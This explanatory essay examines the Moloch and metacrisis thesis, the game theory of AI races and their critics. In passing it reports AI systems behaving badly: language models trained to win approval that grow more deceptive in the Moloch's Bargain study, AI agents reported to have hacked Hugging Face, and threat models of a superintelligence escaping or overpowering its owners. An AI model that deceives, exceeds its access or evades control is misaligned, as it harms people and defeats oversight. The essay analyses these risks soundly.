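# Coordination failure as the root of existential risk: the Moloch and metacrisis thesis

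## What is the Moloch and metacrisis thesis, and who put it forward?

The Moloch and metacrisis thesis is the claim that the gravest dangers facing humanity, including those from artificial intelligence, come mainly from competition. Companies and states take risks that none of them would choose if they could act together, because each expects its rivals to take them anyway. Those who have done most to spread the idea are Liv Boeree, a British former poker champion who now hosts a podcast about game theory, and Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher and founding member of the Consilience Project, which works on public understanding of catastrophic risks. Boeree calls this kind of competition Moloch, after a god of child sacrifice. Schmachtenberger treats it as one part of a "metacrisis", his name for the shared drivers that he believes produce many catastrophic risks at once, from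 war and ecological damage to engineered pandemics and AI.

Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the research on existential risk from AI concerns technical alignment, the engineering problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Boeree and Schmachtenberger do not deny that this problem needs solving, but their claim is about why people would build and release powerful systems before anyone had solved it.

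### A crowd on its feet

Boeree likes to explain the mechanism with a seated concert crowd, as she did for the cardiologist Eric Topol in *Liv Boeree* (January 2024). A few people near the front stand up to get a better view. They block the view of the people behind them, who stand up too, and row by row everyone ends up standing. Nobody has a better view than before, and everybody has to stand for the rest of the show. In the version she gave on the Hear This Idea podcast, in *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, the noise also stops people from agreeing to sit down again.

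The standing crowd is a coordination failure, an outcome worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together. It results from a multipolar trap, a competition among several parties in which each gains by giving up something of value (here, a comfortable seat) but all end up worse off. Boeree uses the two terms more or less interchangeably, but a coordination failure can arise without competition. For example, hospitals whose record systems cannot exchange files are all worse off, but they did not end up that way by trying to beat each other.

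Nobody in the stadium has made a mistake, either, because a person who sits down alone loses the view and changes nothing for anyone else. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Boeree said on another podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), that Moloch is usually a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the two-player version, each prisoner does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep quiet than if they both inform.

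### From "Howl" to "Meditations on Moloch"

The name Moloch comes from a biblical legend. In Boeree's telling, a cult sacrificed its own children to Moloch to win wars. Allen Ginsberg used Moloch as a symbol of modern civilization in his mid-1950s poem "Howl", in lines such as "Moloch whose mind is pure machinery" (reprinted in Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*). Splice Today's *The Many Faces of Moloch* traces the image from "Howl" and the 1927 film *Metropolis*, in which an underground machine turns into a fiery-mouthed demon, to the blogger Scott Alexander and then to Boeree's videos.

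Alexander supplied the game theory in *Meditations on Moloch*, which he published on his blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. Many readers of "Howl" take Moloch to be capitalism, but Alexander thought that was only part of it. He found in the poem the question of who keeps a system going if everybody hates it, and he answered that nobody does. He liked using a demon to represent the system because speaking of the system as an agent makes it obvious how little it resembles one.

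He asks the reader to imagine a country with two rules. Every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks, criticizes or fails to enforce either rule. The rules would last even if everyone hated them, because the others would kill the first person to disobey.

Alexander then gives fourteen real or nearly real cases, including arms races, fish farms that pollute a shared lake, and cancer. The clearest is a Malthusian fable about rats that reach an empty island. They live well and make art until their population reaches the ten thousand that the island can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out. Alexander sees a general pattern in which competitors who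 sacrifice a value for an advantage prosper and those who refuse disappear. Once all the survivors have made the sacrifice, they have lost both the value and the advantage. The process then repeats with the next value, until nothing remains except what helps a competitor win.

Only ten of the fourteen cases fit that description. In the other four (college admissions, scientific publishing, corporate welfare and the US Congress), Alexander concedes that competition is too weak to ruin anyone who holds out and only blocks improvements that everybody can see. That is a much milder complaint, and a reader can find the Congress example convincing without accepting any claim about the end of all human values.

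Alexander names four things that have so far kept the world from ending up like the island. Spare resources let people do things that do not help them compete. Physical limits restrict how far competition can go, since even a sect trying to outbreed everyone else must wait nine months for each baby. Markets and elections partly reward people for giving others what they want, so a coffee plantation has to please its customers and offer terms that workers will accept. People also coordinate, both through laws backed by force and through guilds, friendships and the shunning of cheats.

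He predicts that technology will weaken all four. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves until they had used up any surplus. Robots that pick coffee would remove a plantation owner's reason to care what the workers want. Better propaganda would make winning votes depend less on governing well. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would have more power than all the people trying to coordinate against it. He thinks that if nobody intervenes, the process will end with either a superintelligence that pursues some arbitrary goal at the expense of everything else, or an economy of copied minds that have edited out whatever isn't economically useful.

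Critics found this too bleak. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* mainly objects that Alexander assumes completely selfish behaviour, and argues that niceness can win if selfishness is set at 95% instead of 100%. The economist Robin Hanson, from whom Alexander had taken the scenario of copied minds, replied in Overcoming Bias' *Earth A Status Report* that competition has governed life for four billion years without coming close to destroying all value. This is a good answer to Alexander's rat example but a weaker one to his forecast, because nearly all of Hanson's evidence comes from the period in which Alexander agrees that the brakes on competition held.

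Later readings of *Meditations on Moloch* can obscure Alexander's own remedy, a "Gardener" over the whole universe. His candidate for the role was a superintelligence that shares human values. He did not put his hope in treaties. He argued that a single country that restrained itself would lose to neighbours that did not, and that a ruler strong enough to end all competition might be another Stalin. He expected machines that design smarter machines to improve so fast that one system could pull far ahead and suppress every rival permanently. If several competitors reached superintelligence together, he thought humanity was doomed.

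The essay that gave the coordination thesis its name ends by proposing an engineering project, which is to build the first superintelligence with the right values. That depends on solving technical alignment and hoping that the developers have decent intentions. The plan also fits poorly with a warning about races, since a developer who believed in it would have a strong reason to try to build superintelligence first.

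### Schmachtenberger and Boeree

Schmachtenberger published his version, *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, on his website, Civilization Emerging. What Is Emerging's *Rise of the Emergentsia 2 feeling gobschmacht about the phase shift* dates the statement, which is a few hundred words long, to June 2018. In it he claims that all existential and catastrophic risks of human origin are symptoms of two "generator functions", his term for underlying causes that keep producing new risks. One is win-lose competition multiplied by exponentially improving technology, which is close to Alexander's argument. The other is that the built world, which cannot repair itself, consumes the living systems it depends on.

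Schmachtenberger sees a gap between power and judgment beneath both generator functions. He argues that science has given people a sound theory of causation, and with it enormous power, but that they have no equally sound theory of how to choose, so they fall back on playing to win. He concludes that any civilization that leaves the generator functions in place will destroy itself. He offers no numbers or cases, and the number of generator functions has varied, with the description of an episode of the podcast Emerge crediting him with three. The idea of common causes has stayed constant, and he repeated it on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 7*).

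AI does not appear in the 2018 statement. It became central in 2023, when Schmachtenberger talked with the podcaster Nate Hagens about AI speeding up the whole metacrisis in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023).

Boeree had a very different background. She finished a physics degree at Manchester in 2005 with student debt and, as she told Topol, applied to television game shows for the money. One show taught beginners to play poker and offered a £100,000 prize. She did not win it, but she put off a career in astrophysics and went on to win a European Poker Tour championship and a World Series of Poker bracelet. In 2014 she co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, which has raised more than $14 million for charities, and in 2019 she retired from poker.

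She credits Alexander's essay with inspiring her to make videos about the problem. Her first film was about the beauty filters that retouch faces on Instagram. She told Hear This Idea that filtered photographs of her got more likes, and that once she had seen the filtered version she no longer liked the original. Other influencers said the filters made them feel terrible too, but each still had a reason to keep using them.

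The two strands met on 30 March 2023, when Boeree launched her Win-Win podcast with a conversation with Schmachtenberger, *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* (2023). She gave a TED talk that autumn, and TED released the video, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI* (2023), on 9 November. She began with beauty filters and sensational news, then argued that AI companies face the same kind of trap, in which they give up safety. She quoted, without naming him, the Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, who had said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". The remark reminded her of herself as a poker player in her early twenties, and she did not think it showed a good frame of mind for building artificial general intelligence. She proposed that the leaders of AI companies turn the contest into a race to the top on safety.

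Boeree shared her *TED talk on Moloch and AI* on a forum for effective altruists, where a researcher in game theory and AI alignment liked nearly all of it but doubted that last step. Leaders who refused to play might get fired, so their willingness to refuse could matter less than the consequences they would face. This objection applies Boeree's own argument to her conclusion, and she has since accepted much of it. She told Topol that even perfectly enlightened executives would face the dilemma.

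Liv Boeree still invites listeners to "help defeat Moloch" in the description of her podcast, *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*. In April 2026 she had the policy writer Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo discuss whether governments or markets should control AI. The podcast also covers the technical problem. According to the notes for a September 2025 episode with the entrepreneur Emmett Shear, the AI labs are a long way from proving that anyone can safely control a superintelligence.

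Boeree's most careful claim is about the incentives in an industry. She doesn't object to competition itself, and on Clearer Thinking she praised the Olympics and the rival teams that found the Higgs boson. In her account, competition becomes harmful when the reward to each player no longer matches the good of the whole, and governments can sometimes fix that, as they did when the Montreal Protocol banned the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. She was less careful when the host, Spencer Greenberg, asked whether Moloch was a source of many of the world's biggest problems. She answered that it was "arguably" *the* source, borrowing the phrase "generator function".

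Schmachtenberger's claim is about civilization, so a well-run AI industry would not satisfy him. In a 2023 remark quoted in organism.earth's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, he warned that any group that builds increasingly general AI to serve a goal narrower than the thriving of all life will end up destroying that thriving. Taken literally, this makes success at technical alignment part of the danger, because an aligned system would do exactly what its owner wanted, however narrow the goal. The warning would also apply to a cartel of cautious developers who had agreed only to make money safely.

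### What "root" can mean

The claim that coordination failure is the root of existential risk can mean at least three things. Coordination failure could be a necessary cause, without which the catastrophe would not happen, a shared cause of many different risks, or the best place to intervene.

In the example of the concert crowd, a necessary cause, a shared cause and the best place to intervene can easily be three different things. The people at the front who stood up first are a necessary cause of that evening's sore legs. The wish for a good view is a cause shared by every standing crowd, but it would not be sensible to try to abolish it. The best place to intervene may be the architecture, because in a steep enough stand people can see over anyone in front of them without anyone having to agree to anything.

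Boeree said that companies cut safety because their rivals might. This makes competition a necessary cause, so the claim fails if a developer with no rivals would build the same dangerous system. She also told Greenberg that deliberate cruelty falls outside Moloch, yet one of the dangers she raised with Topol is that AI will help a terrorist make a pathogen. Competition might explain how the terrorist got the tool, but it does not explain his intent to do harm.

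Schmachtenberger asserts that the risks have common generators and concludes that a viable civilization must remove them. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because a shared cause is not necessarily the best place to intervene. Alexander believed in the shared cause just as firmly, but he thought the place to intervene was the design of a machine.

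## Does competition really push AI developers to neglect safety?

In Boeree's account of the AI race, each lab would like to build safely but fears that a less careful rival will get there first, so everyone hurries. She told Topol that "the slow boring stuff like safety checks" suffers as a result. Whether a lab would reason this way depends on how much it gains by hurrying and how much of the resulting danger falls on the lab itself.

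### A race with made-up numbers

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, or both rush, each wins half the time. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time. Each lab that rushes also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, in which each lab would lose L, whoever caused it.

A lab that switches from careful to rushing raises its chance of winning by 30 points, from 50% to 80% against a careful rival and from 20% to 50% against a rusher. Rushing is therefore worth 30 either way, and it costs the lab 0.1L in extra risk. Both labs rush if L is below 300. These are the average results for two values of L:

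| | L = 200 | L = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| One rushes | 60 for the rusher, 0 for the careful lab | 40 for the rusher, −20 for the careful lab |
| Both rush | 10 each | −30 each |

At L = 200 this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and end up with 10 each instead of the 50 each they would get if both were careful. Neither wins more often, because two rushers split the prize just as two careful labs do. A lone rusher gains 10 while its rival loses 50, but it has no reason to count the rival's loss.

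At L = 400 there is no trap, because each lab prefers to be careful even if the other rushes, without needing a treaty or moral motives. So the example supports Boeree's argument best for moderate harms, such as a scandal or a lawsuit, and least for human extinction, which is about as large a loss as a lab could suffer.

The result also depends on the assumption that a lone rusher wins 80% of the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, partly because reliable systems have benefits. If customers avoided unreliable systems, so that a lone rusher won only 60% of the time, rushing would be worth only 10, and the trap would disappear above L = 100.

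### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the best-known formal model of the problem. In the model, each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

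After that, only the winner's safety level matters. The project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team can have high enmity without hating its rivals, and its enmity is low whenever it thinks disaster would be far worse than coming second.

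In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins now carries an extra ε risk of disaster. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), which leaves a 1 − µ/(en) chance of disaster. If µ/(en) exceeds 1, teams choose total safety.

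With full enmity and µ = 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five. In the two-team case, halving the enmity reduces the chance to zero. A higher µ also makes the race safer, because skill then counts for more and a weak team gains less by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. In the two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival just behind it cuts safety to stay ahead.

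More rivals usually raise the risk of disaster, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With enmity at 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

The model does not include the option of staying out of the race. Somebody always builds the AI, so the model can show how careful the racers will be but not whether they would rather call off the race.

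### If the race can kill the winner

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, made that option central in a 2023 essay for Time. In a classic arms race, one side can get ahead and win. With AI, she argued, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case rushing is a mistake even for someone who cares only about himself. She compared the AI race to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everybody could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. In April 2026, her *AI as a Trojan horse race* compared it to rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before anyone has checked what is inside.

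In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this to the United States and China. People who want the US to race usually assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption but argue that such an advantage makes racing dangerous. A rival facing permanent defeat might attack the project before it was finished. An AI able to overpower any army could also overpower its owner, and even an obedient one would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

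One analysis concludes that the AI race between states is a trust dilemma. In its illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state does best by matching what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. But the conclusion depends on valuing mutual restraint (10) above racing alone (2), and a government that wanted supremacy would not accept those values.

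A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, calculates when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. If your rival has paused and you build anyway, you win with probability 1 − p and doom everyone with probability p. If you think doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building is worthwhile only when p is below 10%. If you think it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold, the game becomes a trust dilemma. If your rival is building, however, it is worthwhile to build too at almost any level of risk, since the danger already exists and you might at least win.

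That is why the invented race above had no middle ground. Each lab's recklessness added its own 10 points of risk, which the lab could always remove by being careful. But in the LessWrong model, a lab that pauses alone removes no risk.

Other researchers still defend the prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and derives a race in which everyone underinvests in safety. The formula has no term for catastrophe, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. Governments may well think this way, but a model that leaves out catastrophe cannot show that a state would knowingly race towards it.

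Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find support for both sides in a model of two states that choose whether to race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary how bad the states think catastrophe would be, how far one state leads, how much the winner gains, and how much confidence there is that superintelligence is possible. Both states race when they fear each other more than the AI, especially when they are nearly level. Both pause when they fear catastrophe enough. Between these extremes, in some cases each state will pause only if it trusts the other, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are still narrow but are widening as fear of AI grows.

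Grace's objection corrects Boeree, who described Moloch as usually a prisoner's dilemma with many players. But two states that race because neither trusts the other still end up worse off than if they had acted together, so a stag hunt that goes wrong is also a coordination failure. The remedies differ, because players in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to punish cheats, while players in a stag hunt mainly need to know what the others are doing.

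It can be hard for developers to tell whether their rivals have stopped. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and they fall into a war of attrition when they cannot observe each other well. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about monitoring because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that other states could easily see. They admit that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far less computing power.

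### The least worried go first

Schmachtenberger responds that the people who believe Grace are not the ones leading AI development. In his conversation with Hagens, he said that whoever takes the risks less seriously spends less on safety analysis and gets to market first. Early revenue then pays for lobbying, and the winners can tell regulators that the risks are small. Those who did the analysis and decided not to build understand the risks but have no power.

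In the invented race, one lab may rush simply because it underestimates the risk. Suppose L is 400, so that two well-informed labs would both be careful, but one lab believes that its rushing adds only 2 points of risk instead of 10. It expects to gain 30 and lose 8 by rushing, so it rushes and wins 80% of the time. Its careful rival faces the same danger with only a 20% chance of winning. The mistaken lab would rush at any L below 1,500.

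This is a good reply to Grace, because her argument doesn't protect anyone from a competitor who disagrees with it. But it also describes a different problem from a multipolar trap, in which everyone can see the bad outcome coming and would give something up to avoid it. Schmachtenberger's optimist doesn't expect a bad outcome, so he wouldn't sign an agreement to prevent one.

An AI developer could face pressure to hurry even without a rival. Schmachtenberger himself imagined a parent whose daughter is dying of cancer and who does not want to hear about slowing down the systems that might save her. That parent would want a monopolist to hurry too.

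### People and language models in competition

Experiments can at least test whether competition changes behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's previous choice and on who was ahead. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, much like the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' fourth pattern.

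*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game played by language models. A safe move advances a company by 1 step at a small cost, while an unsafe move advances it by 1.5 steps but raises its risk of a setback. Only the winner can suffer the setback. The game is therefore a fair test of the temptation to neglect safety but a poor model of existential risk, where the losers would suffer too.

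*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used language models in place of human competitors. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, voted for the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. They then tested the models on new material and used GPT-4o to check for deception and other harmful content.

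The trained models generally won more often and produced harmful content more often. Under the second method, the trained Qwen beat its untrained version in 57.5% of social media contests, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The trained Llama won 55.9% of its sales contests, and the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Across both models and both methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell, from 7.8% to 5.5% under the second method. El and Zou also showed 925 pairs of Llama's sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time.

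Some of the results fit the title poorly. Under the first method, Qwen's misleading pitches rose by more than half, from 0.9% to 1.4%, but it gained less than a tenth of a percentage point in sales contests. The abstract obscures such unevenness by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales from one training method with a 14% rise in deception from the other.

More importantly, El and Zou did not test whether rivalry makes companies reckless. The competing texts in their study came from the same model, and no developer had to decide whether to skip a safety test because of a rival. A monopolist that trained its chatbot to please customers could get the same result. The study does provide good evidence that training a model to win approval can make it less honest.

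### What the companies have done

A lab can neglect safety without skipping any tests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and draws people and machines away from it. The clearest public case is OpenAI, which in July 2023 promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem of controlling superintelligence. When Boeree talked to Topol six months later, he said that OpenAI deserved some credit for the promise but that so far it was only words.

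Half a dozen people familiar with the team responsible told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise, and that its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips even though the team never came close to using 20%. Quartz noted that the terms were vague, and that one source did not know whether the company meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the real share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI has replied that it made the promise to safety research in general, not to that team.

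OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark Fortune quoted that August.

Boeree would predict all this, and Schmachtenberger had described the whole industry in similar terms a year earlier. OpenAI began as a nonprofit because its founders worried that Google's DeepMind was ahead, and Anthropic broke away from OpenAI to put safety first, but in his view both ended up in the race. Each could tell itself that the most ethical developer ought to win. Still, Leike complained about products, not rivals. A company with no competitors and millions of paying customers might also have kept its best chips for serving them, and none of the reports shows which motive was decisive.

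OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that competition does not always push developers to neglect safety. Fortune reported that OpenAI said in August it had paused AI training for two weeks after its own AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not pause alone, even briefly. But a two-week pause sacrifices little, and OpenAI itself bore the embarrassment of the hack, so its own L in the invented race was high. It is much harder to stop for a disaster that has not happened yet and would harm everyone.

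The following month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) starts from his proposal and models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. In the model, two equally advanced firms can both pause without a treaty while their systems are only slightly more capable than safety methods can handle, but they race once their systems are far beyond that point. The model assumes that risk rises more and more slowly as capabilities grow, so a firm that is already deep in danger adds little risk by going further. There is also an equilibrium in which the firms race from the start, and it remains even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities do in the race.

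Amodei is willing to slow down, as Boeree had asked AI leaders to do in her TED talk. The researcher who warned Boeree that such a leader might get fired advised changing the conditions so that companies can compete on safety, rather than telling them to. A slowdown that includes rivals fits that advice, because a chief executive can defend it to investors far more easily than stopping alone.

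## Do AI and other catastrophic risks share one root cause?

Amodei's proposal would slow down one technology. Schmachtenberger thinks that even a complete success of that kind would achieve little, because the competition behind the AI race also drives arms races, overfishing and the spread of dangerous biotechnology, and would soon produce a new danger. Some steps in his argument are much stronger than others.

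### Lions, plows and drift nets

Schmachtenberger's argument, as he explained it on The Jim Rutt Show, begins with animals. Lions and gazelles compete without wiping each other out because both change slowly, through genetic mutation. If lions get a little faster, they eat the slowest gazelles, and the next generation of gazelles is faster too. The most fearsome lion is at most about twice as dangerous as an average one. Humans escaped this balance with tools, which improve much faster than prey can adapt. No shark can catch fish like a trawler with a mile-long net, and a president with nuclear weapons can kill vastly more people than an ordinary citizen can. He compares humans with such tools to lions that suddenly become a thousand times faster, eat every gazelle and then starve.

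People use this power in what he calls rivalrous games, in which one group can get ahead at the expense of outsiders or of something everybody shares. When one player wins with a new tool, the others copy it, so all the players grow more powerful and the contest continues. He concludes that the contest must end in self-destruction because the planet is finite. This reasoning underlies the first of his two generator functions.

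Schmachtenberger calls a technology "obligate" if rivals must adopt it once one party has it. His example, in a conversation with Hagens, was the plow. A culture that revered the spirit of the buffalo would not castrate one and whip it across a field all day to pull a plow. But people who did so grew more food, had more children and survived bad weather, so they outcompeted the cultures that refused. He offered this as a thought experiment and said it did not happen exactly this way anywhere.

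Nintil accepts that farmers may have outcompeted hunter-gatherers while living worse, but partly blames ignorance about diet and the glorification of war. Schmachtenberger also gave an apparent counterexample when he described the Sabbath as a law against a multipolar trap. Without it, he said, people who worked seven days a week would get ahead and everyone else would have to follow. Jews who kept the Sabbath gave up a seventh of their working time, yet have outlasted the Babylonian and Roman empires that conquered them.

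The second generator function Schmachtenberger describes in his statement on Civilization Emerging is a built world that consumes the nature it depends on. That world grows more dangerous as its parts become more connected, because one failure can set off more. None of this requires rivalry. A single world government that mined and polluted carelessly would run into the same limits, so Schmachtenberger has described two separate causes rather than a shared root.

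Schmachtenberger calls AI an accelerant of every other risk. AI can improve weapons, viruses, propaganda and the chips that run the next AI, whereas owning a nuclear weapon does not make anyone better at designing viruses. A system that searches for drugs can also search for poisons. Even gains in efficiency can do harm, because cheaper mining makes it profitable to dig in places that companies had left alone. He counts an AI that escapes human control as one risk among many, and thinks the ordinary use of AI by companies and armies makes all the others worse.

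Schmachtenberger's claim that self-destruction is inevitable is the weakest part of his argument. In the hypothetical race between two labs, neither wanted to rush once a disaster would harm it badly enough, so the trap disappeared. More powerful technology makes a contest more destructive, but it also gives competitors more reason to avoid one. Schmachtenberger accepts this for nuclear deterrence, which works by making clear that even the winner would lose. This incentive is weaker for climate change, where the damage comes slowly and falls largely on other people.

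Schmachtenberger's account of the root cause has also changed. His overview of risks on Civilization Emerging says that "[almost] all" catastrophic risks share the same generator functions, and adds short-term decision-making and broken feedback loops to the list. The "almost" is needed because the overview includes volcanoes and asteroids. In 2023 he told Hagens that the underlying dynamic was the pursuit of narrow goals. By the end of the conversation he had traced it to a habit of seeing parts instead of wholes, an idea he took from the physicist David Bohm. But people pursuing a narrow goal also eradicated smallpox. A root cause ought to help explain why some projects end in disaster and others don't, and this one is too general to do that.

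### Is the market already a superintelligence?

Schmachtenberger often describes the economy in the language of AI safety. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Markets reward some people for finding new ways to make money and others for scaling them up, much as a program searches for a good strategy and then optimizes it. Adam Smith thought an invisible hand would guide this process towards the common good. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that companies, states and the world as a whole are "already a general autonomous superintelligence", which runs on human brains and serves everyone's narrow goals. On this view, humanity built its first misaligned superintelligence long ago, and that system is now building a second one through AI.

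Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that corporations are not superintelligences. They do far better than individuals at work that many people can divide up, so Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft entering a Go tournament in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player. Companies don't think faster than the people in them, they can't redesign their employees' brains, and their strategy is often worse than what their cleverest employee would have chosen. Their directors would also object to a plan that killed them. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* similarly allows the label only in a limited sense. It says corporations come closest to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, a term he reserves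 for systems much more powerful than any human group today.

Schmachtenberger could reply that he means the whole market, which can do things no single company can. But the market has even less of a will of its own than a company does. When governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, some manufacturers lobbied against it, and others saw a chance to sell substitutes. Nothing acted to defend the market as a whole, whereas a superintelligence with its own goals would presumably have defended itself. The comparison vividly illustrates how a system can produce results that nobody in it wants, but it is misleading about how hard such a system is to correct.

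### How much time does removing one risk buy?

Schmachtenberger argues for starting with the root cause, because dealing with some of the risks while leaving that cause alone will "only buy a tiny bit of time". Whether this is true depends on the size of each risk.

Suppose civilization faces five risks, including AI, and each has a 0.2% chance of destroying it in any year. The total is about 1% a year, so the expected time until catastrophe is 100 years. Removing one risk extends this only to 125 years. If AI instead carries a risk of 0.8% a year and the other four carry 0.05% each, the total is the same, but removing AI extends the expected time to 500 years. The table also shows what would happen if people could weaken a shared cause enough to halve every risk.

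| Expected years until catastrophe | Five equal risks | AI much the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100 | 100 |
| Remove AI risk only | 125 | 500 |
| Halve all five risks | 200 | 200 |

Working on the root is better in the first world and much worse in the second. The five risks could share a cause in either world, so showing that they do does not settle where to start. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) look more like the second world. He put the existential risk over the next century at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from nuclear war. These are educated guesses, but Schmachtenberger offers no figures that suggest the first world instead.

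Schmachtenberger's better argument is that new risks will keep arriving. Suppose that AI is by far the largest risk, as in the second world, but that every 20 years a new invention adds a risk of 0.2% a year. The expected time until catastrophe is then about 69 years if nobody does anything and about 115 if somebody removes the risk from AI. That is a gain of 46 years, compared with 400 if no new risks arrive. So his conclusion depends heavily on how often new risks appear and on whether civilization learns to handle the old ones in the meantime.

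His description of AI as an accelerant weakens his argument here. If, in the example of five equal risks, half of each of the four non-AI risks comes from AI helping weapons makers, polluters and others, then stopping AI would cut the total to 0.4% a year and give 250 years. Making AI systems obey their owners would still give only 125 years, because the owners could go on using them in the same ways. The more AI worsens the other risks, the stronger the case for dealing with AI first, though that case favours restraint over technical alignment alone.

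### The third attractor

In the study of complex systems, an attractor is a state a system tends to move towards. Schmachtenberger thinks civilization has two bad ones. The first is catastrophe, which he expects if competition continues. The second is tyranny, which he expects if somebody gains enough power to prevent catastrophe, because nobody could then hold them in check. He wants a third attractor, in which people can stop one another from doing catastrophic harm without handing control to a single ruler or a central AI. He expects this to require a wiser way of making collective decisions than markets or today's democracies, and he thinks computers could make it possible, much as the printing press helped make modern democracy possible.

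Jonah Wilberg's *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* collects proposals related to this idea. Schmachtenberger's examples include new voting systems and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy, in which citizens vote online on one another's statements and software shows where opposing groups agree. Wilberg adds AI advisers for governments, AI designed to help people cooperate, and research on preventing coups that use AI.

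Some of these may be worth doing, but they fall far short of a design for a civilization. They do not explain who would enforce a decision against a state that rejected it. Taiwan's online consultations take place in a country with courts and police, and they cannot settle its most dangerous rivalry, with China. Wilberg says metacrisis theory tends not to explore policy in detail. He also argues, sensibly, that a third attractor must be something the present system could realistically turn into, or it is just a utopia.

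Schmachtenberger's argument about the plow makes that test hard to pass, because a wise society that restrained its technology would lose to a reckless neighbour. Hagens asked whether AI built to serve all life would lose in the same way, since armies and giant corporations would have far more resources. Schmachtenberger said that "it doesn't look good", and hoped that enough people would agree to slow the race down. He acknowledged that he had described what people need to put into practice but not how to do it.

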